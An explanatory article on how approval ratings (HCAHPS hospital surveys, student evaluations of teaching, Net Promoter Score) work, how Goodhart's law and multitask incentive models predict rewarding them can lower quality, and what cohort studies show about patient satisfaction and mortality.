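# Degradation of satisfaction and approval metrics in medicine, education and customer service

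## What approval ratings are and how institutions use them

An approval rating is a score that the recipient of a service gives to its provider. Patients rate hospitals and doctors, students rate courses and lecturers, and customers rate car dealers, banks and telephone companies. Organisations first collected these scores to learn what people thought of their service. Many now also act on them. American hospitals gain or lose a little money based on their scores, universities consult them before granting tenure, and some firms use them to set bonuses. Doctors, economists and education researchers disagree about whether acting on the scores improves the service, has little effect on it, or slowly damages it.

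### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

A hospital wants its patients to get well, a university wants its students to learn, and a car maker wants its dealers to treat buyers well. These aims are targets, and they are hard to measure. A surgeon's repair may fail ten years later, and a university cannot easily check what its graduates remember. Managers therefore use a proxy, which is something they can measure and hope will move with the target. Approval ratings, waiting times and exam results are all proxies.

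In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This became Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its link with the target once people are rewarded for raising it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave the law its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued around the same time that pressure on an indicator also distorts the process behind it. A rating can become less accurate without the product or service getting worse, as when a car salesman begs customers for a ten. But a doctor who writes a needless prescription to please a patient raises the rating by practising worse medicine.

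### What the person served can judge

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973, and car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer can see whether the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the repair it got.

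*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler. If the car needs only a new gasket but the mechanic replaces the whole cooler, the leak stops and the customer leaves content, having paid too much. If the cooler is broken and the mechanic fits only a gasket, the repair holds for a few days. A satisfaction survey sent the next morning would find a contented customer in both cases. Such things happen often enough to matter. In a field experiment the paper reports, one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

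Similarly, a hospital patient knows whether her pain has eased and whether the staff were kind, but she seldom knows whether the scan was necessary or whether she would have recovered just as fast without the drug. Cal Poly Academic Senate's *Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience* (2026), from a Californian state university, holds that students can report well on their own experience of a course but are not in a position to assess the lecturer's command of the subject or how far the class achieved the course's learning objectives.

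Few services are pure credence goods, meaning goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Patients, for example, are the best and often the only source of information about noise at night or a doctor's manner. An overall rating combines what the rater knows with what the rater can only guess, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

### The instruments

The best-documented instrument is HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps"), the standard US survey of patients after a hospital stay. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme for older Americans, has published each hospital's results since 2008. *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024), on the survey's official website, HCAHPS On-Line, describes the rules. Each month a hospital or its contractor draws a random sample of adults who spent at least one night in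 the hospital for medical, surgical or maternity care, whatever their insurance. Surveyors contact them between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave, and nobody may hand out the form on the ward. The sample omits psychiatric patients, prisoners, people who went on to a nursing home or hospice, and people who died in the hospital, so many of the sickest patients never give a rating.

The form has 32 items, 22 of them about the hospital stay. They cover communication with nurses and doctors, explanations of medicines, cleanliness, rest, and help when the patient called for it. Two are overall judgments of the hospital: a rating from 0 to 10, and whether the patient would recommend it.

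CMS gives the most prominence to the "top-box" score, the share of patients who chose the most favourable answer. HCAHPS On-Line's *Summary Analyses* lists the cut-offs as "Always" for most questions about how often something happened, 9 or 10 for the overall rating, and "Definitely yes" for the question about recommending the hospital. A patient who answers "Usually" therefore adds no more to the score than one who answers "Never". CMS defends the method by saying that, in its testing, top-box scores were the most useful to people choosing between hospitals. Before publishing the scores, the agency adjusts them for differences in patient mix and in how hospitals ran the survey.

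Most hospitals' scores are close together. In the April 2026 figures from HCAHPS On-Line (2026), which cover 3,958 hospitals, 72% of patients gave the median hospital a 9 or 10, compared with 78% for a hospital at the 75th percentile. CMS requires at least 300 completed surveys a year from hospitals large enough to collect them. With 300 surveys, and before adjustment, a hospital would move from the median to the 75th percentile if 18 patients answered 9 instead of 8. Small changes in how patients answer can therefore matter a good deal to a hospital, especially because Medicare's value-based purchasing programme ties a small share of hospital payments to performance, including survey scores.

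Universities have no national standard for the student evaluation of teaching (SET), a questionnaire on which students rate a course or its teacher, usually near the end of term. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Student Evaluations of Teaching* describes a form with 11 core items on a five-point scale of agreement, including whether the instructor was available outside class and gave timely feedback. Other forms include an overall rating. In the University of Illinois' *ICES Item Catalog* (2023), an item on the instructor's "overall teaching effectiveness" appears on every questionnaire. At San José State University, tenure and promotion reviews include the results as averages and percentile ranks, alongside departmental norms. At Cal Poly, the response rate has stayed around 40% since autumn 2021, so the students who respond may differ from those who do not.

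Car makers judge and reward their dealerships by a customer satisfaction index (CSI), a score they build from surveys of the dealers' customers. Companies of every other sort favour the Net Promoter Score (NPS), which Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain, introduced in 2003. Colvin (2020), in *The simple metric that's taking over big business*, reported that at least two-thirds of the thousand largest US companies used it. Customers say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they are to recommend the company. The arithmetic is short:

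NPS = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6

If 50 customers in 100 answer 9 or 10, 30 answer 7 or 8, and 20 answer 6 or less, the Net Promoter Score is 50 − 20 = 30. Moving one customer from 8 to 9 raises the score by a point, while moving one from 0 to 6, which must take much more work, leaves it unchanged. The top-box score has a similar quirk, and under either system the easiest gains come from customers who were already close to giving a top rating.

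### Satisfaction and experience

Defenders of patient surveys dislike hearing them called satisfaction surveys. Their defence rests on a distinction in *What Is Patient Experience?*, by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which helped CMS develop HCAHPS. Satisfaction is whether care met the patient's expectations, while experience is whether something happened, or how often. For example, "Were you pleased with your nurses?" measures satisfaction, and "Did the nurse explain the medicine?" measures experience.

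*Accounting for quality*, a study of how health care came to measure the patient's view, credits the survey developer John Ware with arguing that surveys should collect patients' reports of what did and did not happen. According to AHRQ's *The CAHPS Program*, the agency began its family of surveys in 1995 because existing satisfaction surveys differed from sponsor to sponsor and gave little usable information about what had happened during care.

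Expectations affect satisfaction. Two patients who receive identical care can have different opinions of it because they hoped for different things. Questions about specific parts of care also reveal differences between those parts. HCAHPS On-Line's *HCAHPS Survey Individual Question Top-Box Scores* (2025) reports a national average of 87% for nurses' courtesy and respect, but 49% for telling patients about the side effects of a new medicine. Patients who tick "Always" for courtesy evidently do not tick it for everything, and a hospital with a low score for explaining side effects can see what it needs to improve.

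In practice, questionnaires and researchers often blur the distinction between patient experience and patient satisfaction. *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?* (Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues, 2026) found that most patient experience questionnaires contain both kinds of question and that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. HCAHPS also contains both, since its 0 to 10 rating of the hospital is a verdict rather than a report of an event. Even "how often did nurses listen carefully to you?" requires patients to judge what counts as careful, so asking about experience keeps opinion out of some items much better than others.

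Universities have started to ask students about their experiences in a course instead of asking them to rate its effectiveness. The American Sociological Association's *Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019), which some two dozen other scholarly societies endorsed, recommended this and advised universities to stop presenting the form as a rating of effectiveness. In June 2026 Cal Poly's senate endorsed a plan to make the change. Since 2013 the university had asked students whether the instructor and the course were "educationally effective". Under the plan, it would instead ask questions such as whether the instructor kept to clear expectations and whether students felt able to take part.

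### Why institutions adopted ratings

Approval surveys spread partly because they are cheap and easy to run. The American Sociological Association, which is critical of using SETs in personnel decisions, gives this explanation for their spread. Filling out a form takes minutes, while having trained colleagues sit in on lectures takes many hours. Companies welcomed the NPS for a similar reason. The customer surveys it replaced sometimes ran to 100 questions, Colvin writes, and managers needed a long slide deck to explain the results, whereas anyone could use Reichheld's question for free.

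The movement for ratings was also partly democratic, because surveys give a say to people whom professionals had often not asked. Pedersen and colleagues trace patient surveys to consumer research, to campaigns for patients' rights, and to the "new public management" that brought business methods into government. Many countries now require hospitals to measure satisfaction.

I think the best argument for ratings is that courteous treatment is part of the service. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* cites the World Health Organization's view that health systems owe people dignity, autonomy, confidentiality and prompt attention as well as better health. Ratings come close to measuring directly whether patients received these things. A hospital that raises its score by having nurses knock before entering has improved its service, even if patients recover no sooner.

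HCAHPS has included an incentive for hospitals from the start. HCAHPS On-Line lists three purposes: to let people compare hospitals, to make hospitals accountable to the public, and to encourage better care by publishing the results. The last purpose assumes that hospitals will pursue higher scores by giving better care.

### Validity and incentives

People often conflate two questions when they argue publicly about ratings. The validity question is whether higher-rated providers deliver more of the target. The incentive question is whether rewarding the rating changes what providers do, and whether that change harms the target. Much of the research is about validity, and understanding it takes a little statistics.

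A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1, where one falls as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so if ratings and exam results have an r of 0.2, ratings leave 96% of the variation in exam results unaccounted for.

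An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. If 20 of 100 patients in one group return to hospital and 10 of 100 do in the other, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90, and the odds ratio is 2.25. Researchers calculate an adjusted odds ratio with a statistical model that accounts for differences between patients in age, illness and other recorded characteristics.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both things under study and so creates, hides or exaggerates a link between them. For example, sicker patients may give lower ratings and die sooner, however good their doctors are. Statistical adjustment can account for differences in sickness only to the extent that they were recorded.

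A weak correlation between approval ratings and health outcomes is easy to overinterpret, because some of the weakness may come from random measurement error. CMS aims for a reliability of 0.8 in its main hospital scores, where 1 would mean no random error. If the health outcome has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as roughly 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.32.

Suppose patients' ratings of hospitals are uncorrelated with survival, because patients rate quiet and courtesy while survival depends on the surgeons. A hospital offered a bonus for high ratings would then install quieter doors and train its receptionists to be more polite. Patients would sleep better, and the death rate would stay the same. The hospital might have spent the money better, but these changes would not harm patients. The bonus would do harm only if the easiest way to raise ratings took time, money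 or candour away from the care that survival depends on.

A strong correlation between ratings and outcomes doesn't show that rewarding high ratings will improve outcomes. Attentive nursing may raise both ratings and recovery in hospitals where nothing depends on the score. Once a bonus depends on it, managers can look for ways to raise the rating that do nothing for recovery, and the correlation that justified the bonus may weaken. To learn how rewards affect outcomes, researchers need to see what providers do when the reward changes, or compare providers who face the reward with similar ones who do not. The longtime business users of the NPS whom Colvin interviewed agreed that the worst mistake is to attach rewards to the score.

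One concern is that doctors whose pay depends on ratings will provide more care of no clinical benefit because they believe patients will rate them higher for it. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* tests whether that belief is true by examining whether patients of doctors who provide more such care give higher ratings. Even if the belief is false, a doctor who holds it may still order an unnecessary scan.

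## Economic models of how rewarding a rating can lower quality

Universities hope their lecturers will teach well, but they mostly reward them for publishing research. The management scholar Steven Kerr used this example in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In another of his examples, a doctor who tells a sick person he is well may be sued, while one who tells a well person he is sick risks little and may earn a fee. Kerr blamed such arrangements partly on managers' preference for things they can count, and publications are easier to count than good teaching.

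A university that rewards teachers for high student ratings is still doing what Kerr complained about, rewarding A (the students' approval) while hoping for B (their learning), even though the ratings reward something that happens in the classroom. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that this can be reasonable, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and a seemingly inconsistent reward may help them do it. A hospital might reward courtesy, for instance, because it trusts its doctors' consciences to keep their medical care good. That works only if rewarding courtesy doesn't make the care worse, and economists have since worked out when this condition holds.

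### Workers with several tasks

In the older economic theory of pay, a worker had one task. A bonus made him work harder, and the main argument against a large bonus was that it made his pay depend more on luck. The theory could not explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who has several tasks. A bonus then affects how he divides his attention among them as well as how hard he works. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Some might also cheat. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a geography teacher giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve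 her own performance rating.

Suppose an employer can measure task 1 exactly and cannot measure task 2 at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of task 1 then reduces to:

best reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the worker's cost of adding effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of adding effort on task 2 rises as he does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore how much of task 2 he gives up for each extra unit of task 1. If a teacher drops half an hour of discussion for each extra hour of drill, and an hour of discussion is worth twice as much as an hour of drill, the best reward for drill is zero. If discussion is worth more than that, the school should penalise high scores. Work on one task may also make the other easier,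 as when pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to think. C₁₂ is then negative, and the best reward is larger than it would be if the tasks were unrelated.

The argument depends on the teacher leading some discussions without a bonus. Older models usually assumed that nobody makes an effort without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still makes some effort, which a badly chosen bonus can eliminate.

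They apply this to home remodelling. A builder's courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are hard to measure, but finishing on time is easy to measure. If the job is worthless when the builder does none of the unmeasured work, and an hour is equally tiring whichever task he spends it on, then any bonus for punctuality shifts all of his attention to punctuality. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed price. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on the older theory's argument about bad luck.

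Courtesy is unmeasured in this example, and a customer survey is an attempt to measure it. If a builder already earns a bonus for speed, a second bonus for customer ratings might restore some balance. The same survey might create a distortion in surgery, because it would reward courtesy without measuring whether the operation was needed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on fast-food chains in which franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically earned no explicit bonus on sales or profit. An owner loses money if he lets the restaurant run down, but a manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. The difference in pay is evidence that companies avoid narrow bonuses where, according to the theory, they should, but it doesn't show how much quality suffers at companies that pay them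 anyway.

### When paying for satisfaction helps

The best economic case for satisfaction bonuses is that they can correct for employees planning less far ahead than their employer. A salesman who expects to leave within a year gains from a hard sell today and loses nothing when the customer never returns. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt, 1994) models employees who choose between effort with a brief effect and effort with a lasting one. The company can't observe this choice, but customers react to it, so a satisfaction score gives the company indirect information about it. In the model, employees who maximise a suitably weighted sum of sales and satisfaction, net of their own costs, choose the efforts that maximise the company's long-term profit.

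The right weight to give satisfaction depends on how precisely the company can measure it and how short-sighted the employees are. The paper also recommends surveying former and potential customers, because a survey of only current customers misses the people the company has already driven away.

All this requires customers to notice the effort. A car buyer eventually finds out that the salesman exaggerated the fuel economy, but satisfaction scores are a much weaker measure of effort on credence goods such as medical care.

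### A worked example

A small model can show how the same reward can first help and then harm. Suppose a doctor chooses an amount of quality effort, q, and an amount of pleasing effort, p. Quality effort is careful diagnosis, for example, and pleasing effort is anything that raises the rating without improving the medicine. Patients notice quality only dimly, so the rating is 0.3q + p. The doctor's cost of effort is (q² + p²)/2 + 0.5qp. The last term makes each kind of effort harder when there is more of the other, as happens when both compete for the same 15-minute appointment. The doctor also cares about quality for its own sake, with a weight of 1, and earns b for each rating point. She therefore maximises

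q + b(0.3q + p) − (q² + p²)/2 − 0.5qp

| Payment per rating point (b) | Quality effort (q) | Pleasing effort (p) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.84 |

To get these numbers, take the net gain to the doctor from a little more of each kind of effort:

- for quality: 1 + 0.3b − q − 0.5p
- for pleasing: b − p − 0.5q

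With no payment, effort spent pleasing patients has a cost and no benefit, so p is zero and the doctor raises q until the first expression reaches zero, at q = 1. With b = 0.5, p stays at zero and q rises to 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15. Starting to please patients would earn her 0.5 per unit of effort but cost her 0.5 × 1.15 = 0.575, so she doesn't start. Payments up to this size work as the hospital intended, because they only raise the quality of her medicine.

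Pleasing effort becomes worthwhile once b exceeds 0.5 × (1 + 0.3b), which happens at about b = 0.59. Quality is then at its peak of 1.18. Above that payment the doctor uses both kinds of effort, and both expressions equal zero. The second gives p = b − 0.5q, and substituting this into the first gives

q = (1 − 0.2b) / 0.75

Once quality has peaked, each further increase in b lowers it. At b = 1.25 quality is back to 1, its level with no bonus, and at b = 2 it is 0.80. Over the same range the rating rises from 0.35 at the peak of quality to 1.84 at b = 2, so a manager who saw only the ratings would conclude that the larger bonus had worked.

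To see what drives the fall, write w for the rating's weight on quality (0.3 here) and c for the crowding-out term (0.5 here, and always between 0 and 1). Once the doctor uses both kinds of effort,

q = [1 + (w − c)b] / (1 − c²)

Raising b by one unit adds w to the reward for quality and 1 to the reward for effort to please. The extra effort to please makes quality harder to produce, in proportion to c. Quality therefore falls as b rises if w is less than c.

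If w is greater than c, quality never falls. It rises by w per unit of b while p is zero, and by (w − c)/(1 − c²) afterwards. With w = 0.6 and everything else unchanged, quality at the four payments in the table would be 1.00, 1.30, 1.47 and 1.60. At the two higher payments the doctor puts some effort into pleasing patients, but patients notice enough of the medical care for its quality to keep improving.

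The result also depends on the assumption that the doctor cares about quality. In this model, a doctor who does not care about it would provide none at any payment, so the bonus could not make her medicine worse. As in the teaching example, the bonus harms the work of people who were already conscientious.

The model also assigns no value to pleasing effort for the patient, which is too harsh when that effort is kindness. Above b = 0.59, raising the payment by 0.1 lowers quality effort by about 0.027 and raises pleasing effort by about 0.113. This change benefits patients overall if a unit of pleasing effort is worth more to them than about 0.24 units of quality effort. A reassuring explanation might well be worth that much, but an unnecessary scan that exposes the patient to radiation has a negative value.

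### Selecting on a rating and changing behaviour to raise it

Ratings can also guide choices without determining anyone's pay, as when a patient picks the surgeon with the highest score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), written with public policy and AI in mind, separates errors that come from selecting on a proxy from those that come from intervening to change it.

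The simplest selection error occurs because a rating is partly noise. People with very high ratings tend to be both good and lucky. If quality and noise both follow bell curves with equal spread, a surgeon who scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. A patient who chooses that surgeon gets less than the score implies but still does better than by picking at random. A more serious selection error can occur at extreme values, where the usual relationship between ratings and quality may not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

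Neither error requires anyone to change their behavior. Rewards introduce what the paper calls the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. The person being rewarded finds something that affects the measure but that the authorities had ignored, and works on that. Effort spent pleasing patients is one example. Doctors put no effort into this without a bonus, so a researcher comparing their ratings with the quality of their medicine would have had no reason to suspect that it mattered.

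In the worked example, a bonus can make the rating rank two doctors in the wrong order. Dr Adams puts a weight of 0.8 on quality for its own sake, and Dr Baker puts a weight of 1.2. Without a bonus, their quality is 0.8 and 1.2 and their ratings are 0.24 and 0.36, so the rating ranks them correctly. With a bonus of b = 1, their quality is 0.80 and 1.33, but their ratings are 0.84 and 0.73. Dr Baker is still the better doctor but now has the lower rating, because she spends less of the appointment on pleasing patients. In general, when doctors put effort into both quality and pleasing patients, the rating equals b + (w − c)q. If w is less than c, better doctors get lower ratings than worse doctors who face the same bonus.

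Dr Baker's medicine has improved under the bonus and the other doctor's is no worse, so the only harm is that the bonus has made the rating misleading. But a hospital that then dismissed its lowest-rated doctors would dismiss Dr Baker. Tenure reviews combine selection and reward in this way, because they decide who stays and give young lecturers a reason to seek high ratings.

The damage from relying too heavily on a measure depends partly on how large its errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, with frequent large gaps favouring the strong form. On this view, a rating that providers can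 raise only a little by charm is safer than one they can raise almost without limit.

### Buying the rating

Effort spent pleasing the rater at least gives them something during the service, but a provider can also pay for the score directly. *Side Payments in Marketing* (1997), by the same researchers as *Customer Satisfaction Incentives*, studies this using the example of a company whose salespeople rate its sales support staff. The support staff earn more when their rating is higher, and the salespeople's pay may also depend on the rating they give, because managers expect more from people who say they have excellent support.

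The paper proves that such a system almost always gives the two groups a reason to make a deal. Suppose a salesman's pay is highest if he gives a rating of 6, and giving a 7 would cost him $10 but earn the support team $50. The team can offer him $20 for a 7, and both gain. Such deals are almost always possible because a small increase above the rating he would otherwise choose costs him almost nothing.

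The second, more surprising result is that, in theory, the company can anticipate the payments and adjust both groups' bonuses and fixed pay to get the same effort and profit as before. The paper therefore suggests that managers reconsider expensive efforts to police side payments. However, this remedy requires the company to control the pay of both groups. A car maker can change what its dealers earn, but it does not control the wages of the buyers who rate them.

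An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* (1996), describes what happens when raters lose nothing by giving high scores. In one case, employees rated colleagues on a one-to-five scale, the colleagues learned who had given each score, and managers never questioned the results. Under these conditions, employees gave uniformly high marks. In another case, a department had a demanding target for reducing the defects that the next department found in its work. The next department found fewer only because it let more through to final assembly, where they were expensive to fix.

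Lecturers grade the students who rate them, so they can trade higher grades for better ratings. In the model in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives* (Love and Kotchen, 2010), more emphasis on course evaluations worsens grade inflation and can even reduce a professor's teaching effort. In an early draft (Kotchen and Love, 2004), grade inflation also makes students work less, so learning can suffer from less effort by both professors and students. *An economic analysis of the use of student evaluations* (Kanagaretnam, Mathieu and Thevaranjan, 2003) finds conditions under which evaluations raise teaching effort and students' knowledge, and others under which professors manipulate grades instead. A university can't determine from the theory alone which conditions apply to it.

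If raters dislike quality itself, the weight w is negative, and in the worked example even the smallest bonus lowers quality. This can happen in a model by the economist Michela Braga and colleagues, in which good teaching demands effort that some students resent.

### What the models predict

In the worked example, a reward lowers quality only if the provider has an easy way to please raters that takes time away from good work. If raising the rating took as much care as curing the patient, or if kindness took no time, a bonus would do little damage. Raters must also be poor at checking quality, so that w is small. Unless raters dislike quality, the reward must also be large enough to make pleasing them worth the provider's effort.

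These conditions suggest that harm should be rarer when customers can see a service's results, and that a bonus worth a tiny share of income should have little effect or a slight benefit. Strong rewards for credence goods are the most dangerous. Ratings rise in every row of the table, whether quality improves or falls, so researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as survival or performance in a later course.

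## Cohort and hospital studies of patient satisfaction and health outcomes

Several research teams have compared patients' ratings with deaths and complications. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reported the most disputed result, that the Americans most satisfied with their doctors were more likely to die over the next few years than the least satisfied. Most hospital studies find either that better-rated hospitals are somewhat safer or that ratings and safety are only weakly related.

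### Satisfaction and death in a national sample

Fenton and colleagues studied 51,946 adults from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a federal survey that follows a representative sample of Americans for two years at a time. All of them had seen a doctor in the past year. In their first year of the survey, they reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers with equal weight and used the average to divide the patients into quartiles.

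In the second year, patients in the most satisfied quartile had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than those in the least satisfied quartile. They spent 8.8% more on total health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of visiting an emergency department were 8% lower, though that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

The researchers also had death records through the end of 2006 for 36,428 of the patients, covering an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 (3.8%) died. After adjustment for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quartile died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). That amounts to about one extra death per 100 people over the four years.

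Fenton and colleagues suspected overtreatment, since doctors might keep patients happy by granting requests for tests and drugs of little value, and some of that care does harm. They cited earlier Medicare research in which patients in regions where care was more intensive died at higher rates and did not receive better care. They also urged readers to interpret the findings cautiously, because some people may be inclined both to seek more care and to say they are satisfied with it.

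### Objections to the overtreatment explanation

Fenton and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that severe illness explains the association between higher satisfaction and higher mortality. Very sick people may depend more on their doctors and praise them more, and they are also more likely to die. But 28% of the most satisfied patients called their health excellent, compared with 16% of the least satisfied. And when the researchers excluded people in poor health and people with three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio for death rose to 1.44 (1.10 to 1.88). The confidence intervals before and after the exclusion overlap so much that the rise may be chance, but the association should have weakened if the sickest patients had produced it.

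Ron Hays, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, had helped test the questionnaire Fenton's team drew on. In *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (2015), he argued that the effect they reported was too large to believe, because it made a good experience with doctors look more dangerous than a major chronic disease. He also objected that medical care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths. Satisfaction with a doctor does not change the outlook for end-stage pancreatic cancer, for example.

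Hays took the 21% from a paper he co-wrote, Xu, Buta and colleagues' *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2015), which reanalyzed the same survey. It separated deaths that good care can prevent from other deaths. For the most satisfied quartile, the hazard ratio was 1.23 for preventable deaths and 1.26 for the others. Only the second figure was statistically significant, mainly because so few of the deaths were preventable, about 270 out of 1,287. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the association is absent for preventable deaths.

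The similarity of the two figures is a bigger problem for the overtreatment explanation. If the association is just as large for deaths that doctors could not have prevented, then something about the patients probably explains much of it. This argument is not conclusive either, because harsh treatment can hasten a death that no treatment could have prevented.

Hays and his co-authors also objected that Fenton's team had measured satisfaction only once. More than half of the patients were in a different quartile a year later, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey. But random changes like these usually hide an association, so they don't explain well why one appeared. The result for patients in the top quartile in both years is more telling. Their lasting satisfaction should have meant more exposure to harmful care, yet their hazard ratio was only 1.09 compared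 with patients in the bottom quartile both times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

When Xu and colleagues tested the five questions separately, only the one about time was significantly associated with mortality. Patients who said their doctors always spent enough time with them had a hazard ratio of 1.17. Hays attributes this to doctors spending longer with sicker patients.

*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* casts further doubt on overtreatment as the reason satisfied patients die sooner. Doctors whose patients received more low-value care did not get meaningfully better ratings. The one notable difference was that patients of the doctors who gave the most low-value care complained more about appointments running late. This study is also correlational, but if needless care doesn't raise ratings, it can't easily explain the link between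 satisfaction and earlier death.

### The larger study and the problem of adjustment

Fenton's group studied the question again in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), using the same survey and the same five questions for 92,952 adults between 2000 and 2015. They counted deaths during each person's two years in the survey, 907 in total. The new sample covers the years of the first study, so it is not an independent replication.

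The researchers first adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, region and insurance. They then added patients' ratings of their own health and their scores on a short questionnaire about physical and mental health. Finally they added smoking, number of chronic conditions, and use of care. The table compares each quartile's risk of death with that of the least satisfied quartile.

| Satisfaction quartile | Fenton and colleagues (hazard ratio) | Jerant and colleagues, stage 1 (odds ratio) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
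|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Third | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Highest | 1.26 | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

The 2019 abstract calls its figures hazard ratios, but they come from logistic regression, and the paper's tables label them odds ratios. The error matters little in practice because only 1% of people died, so the two measures would be nearly equal.

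In the first stage, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than other patients. The association between satisfaction and death appeared only when the researchers adjusted for health. Jerant and colleagues saw this as an answer to their critics. They reasoned that if hidden illness explained the deaths, adjusting for illness should have weakened the association, but the adjustment strengthened it.

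Satisfied patients reported better health, and people who report better health usually live longer, so the second stage predicted fewer deaths among them than occurred. Their good health may have been masking a real harm. Or they may have been less healthy than they reported, because people who rate their doctors generously may also rate their own health generously.

A made-up example with 2,000 generous raters and 2,000 harsh ones shows how the second possibility works. Half of each group are healthy, with a 1% risk of death, and half are ill, with a 5% risk. Among the generous raters, all of the healthy people and half of the ill people report good health. Among the harsh raters, half of the healthy people and none of the ill people report good health.

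| Reported health | Deaths among generous raters | Deaths among harsh raters |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 5 of 500 (1.0%) |
| Poor | 25 of 500 (5.0%) | 55 of 1,500 (3.7%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |

The two groups are equally healthy and die equally often. But among people who report the same health, the generous raters are more likely to be ill, so they die more often. A researcher who adjusted for reported health would find a higher risk of death among satisfied patients, even though satisfaction did not cause it.

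The 2019 data partly fit this explanation, because the second stage added only patients' own descriptions of their health. The third stage is weak evidence against it, because adding hospital stays and emergency visits, which depend less on a person's temperament, left the odds ratio almost unchanged. However, the count of chronic conditions covered only eight diseases and ignored their severity, so much illness could have gone unmeasured.

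Adjusting for health can also hide a benefit. If good doctors make their patients both healthier and more satisfied, comparing only people in equal health removes part of the doctors' effect. Nobody can tell whether 0.91 or 1.57 is closer to the effect of care without knowing why satisfied patients report better health.

The size of the later estimate is another reason for doubt. In the final stage, being in the most satisfied quartile had an odds ratio of 1.59, compared with 1.79 for being a smoker. The smoking figure understates the harm of smoking, because the model had already adjusted for the poor health that smoking causes. Even so, it is hard to believe that liking one's doctor is nearly as dangerous as smoking over two years.

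Jerant and colleagues also found the association in women only. Women in the survey were generally less likely to die than men, but this advantage disappeared among the most satisfied. The researchers had not predicted this and rightly called the finding speculative. They had tested for differences by at least seven characteristics, including age, race and income. A result as strong as the one for sex would arise by chance about once in 100 tests, so seven independent tests would produce at least one about 7% of the time.

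### Studies that favour satisfaction

Reviews of the wider literature have mostly found that patients report better experiences where care is safer and more effective. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, gathered 55 studies from hospitals and primary care. They counted 429 positive associations between patients' experience and measures of safety or effectiveness, 127 cases of no association, and few negative associations.

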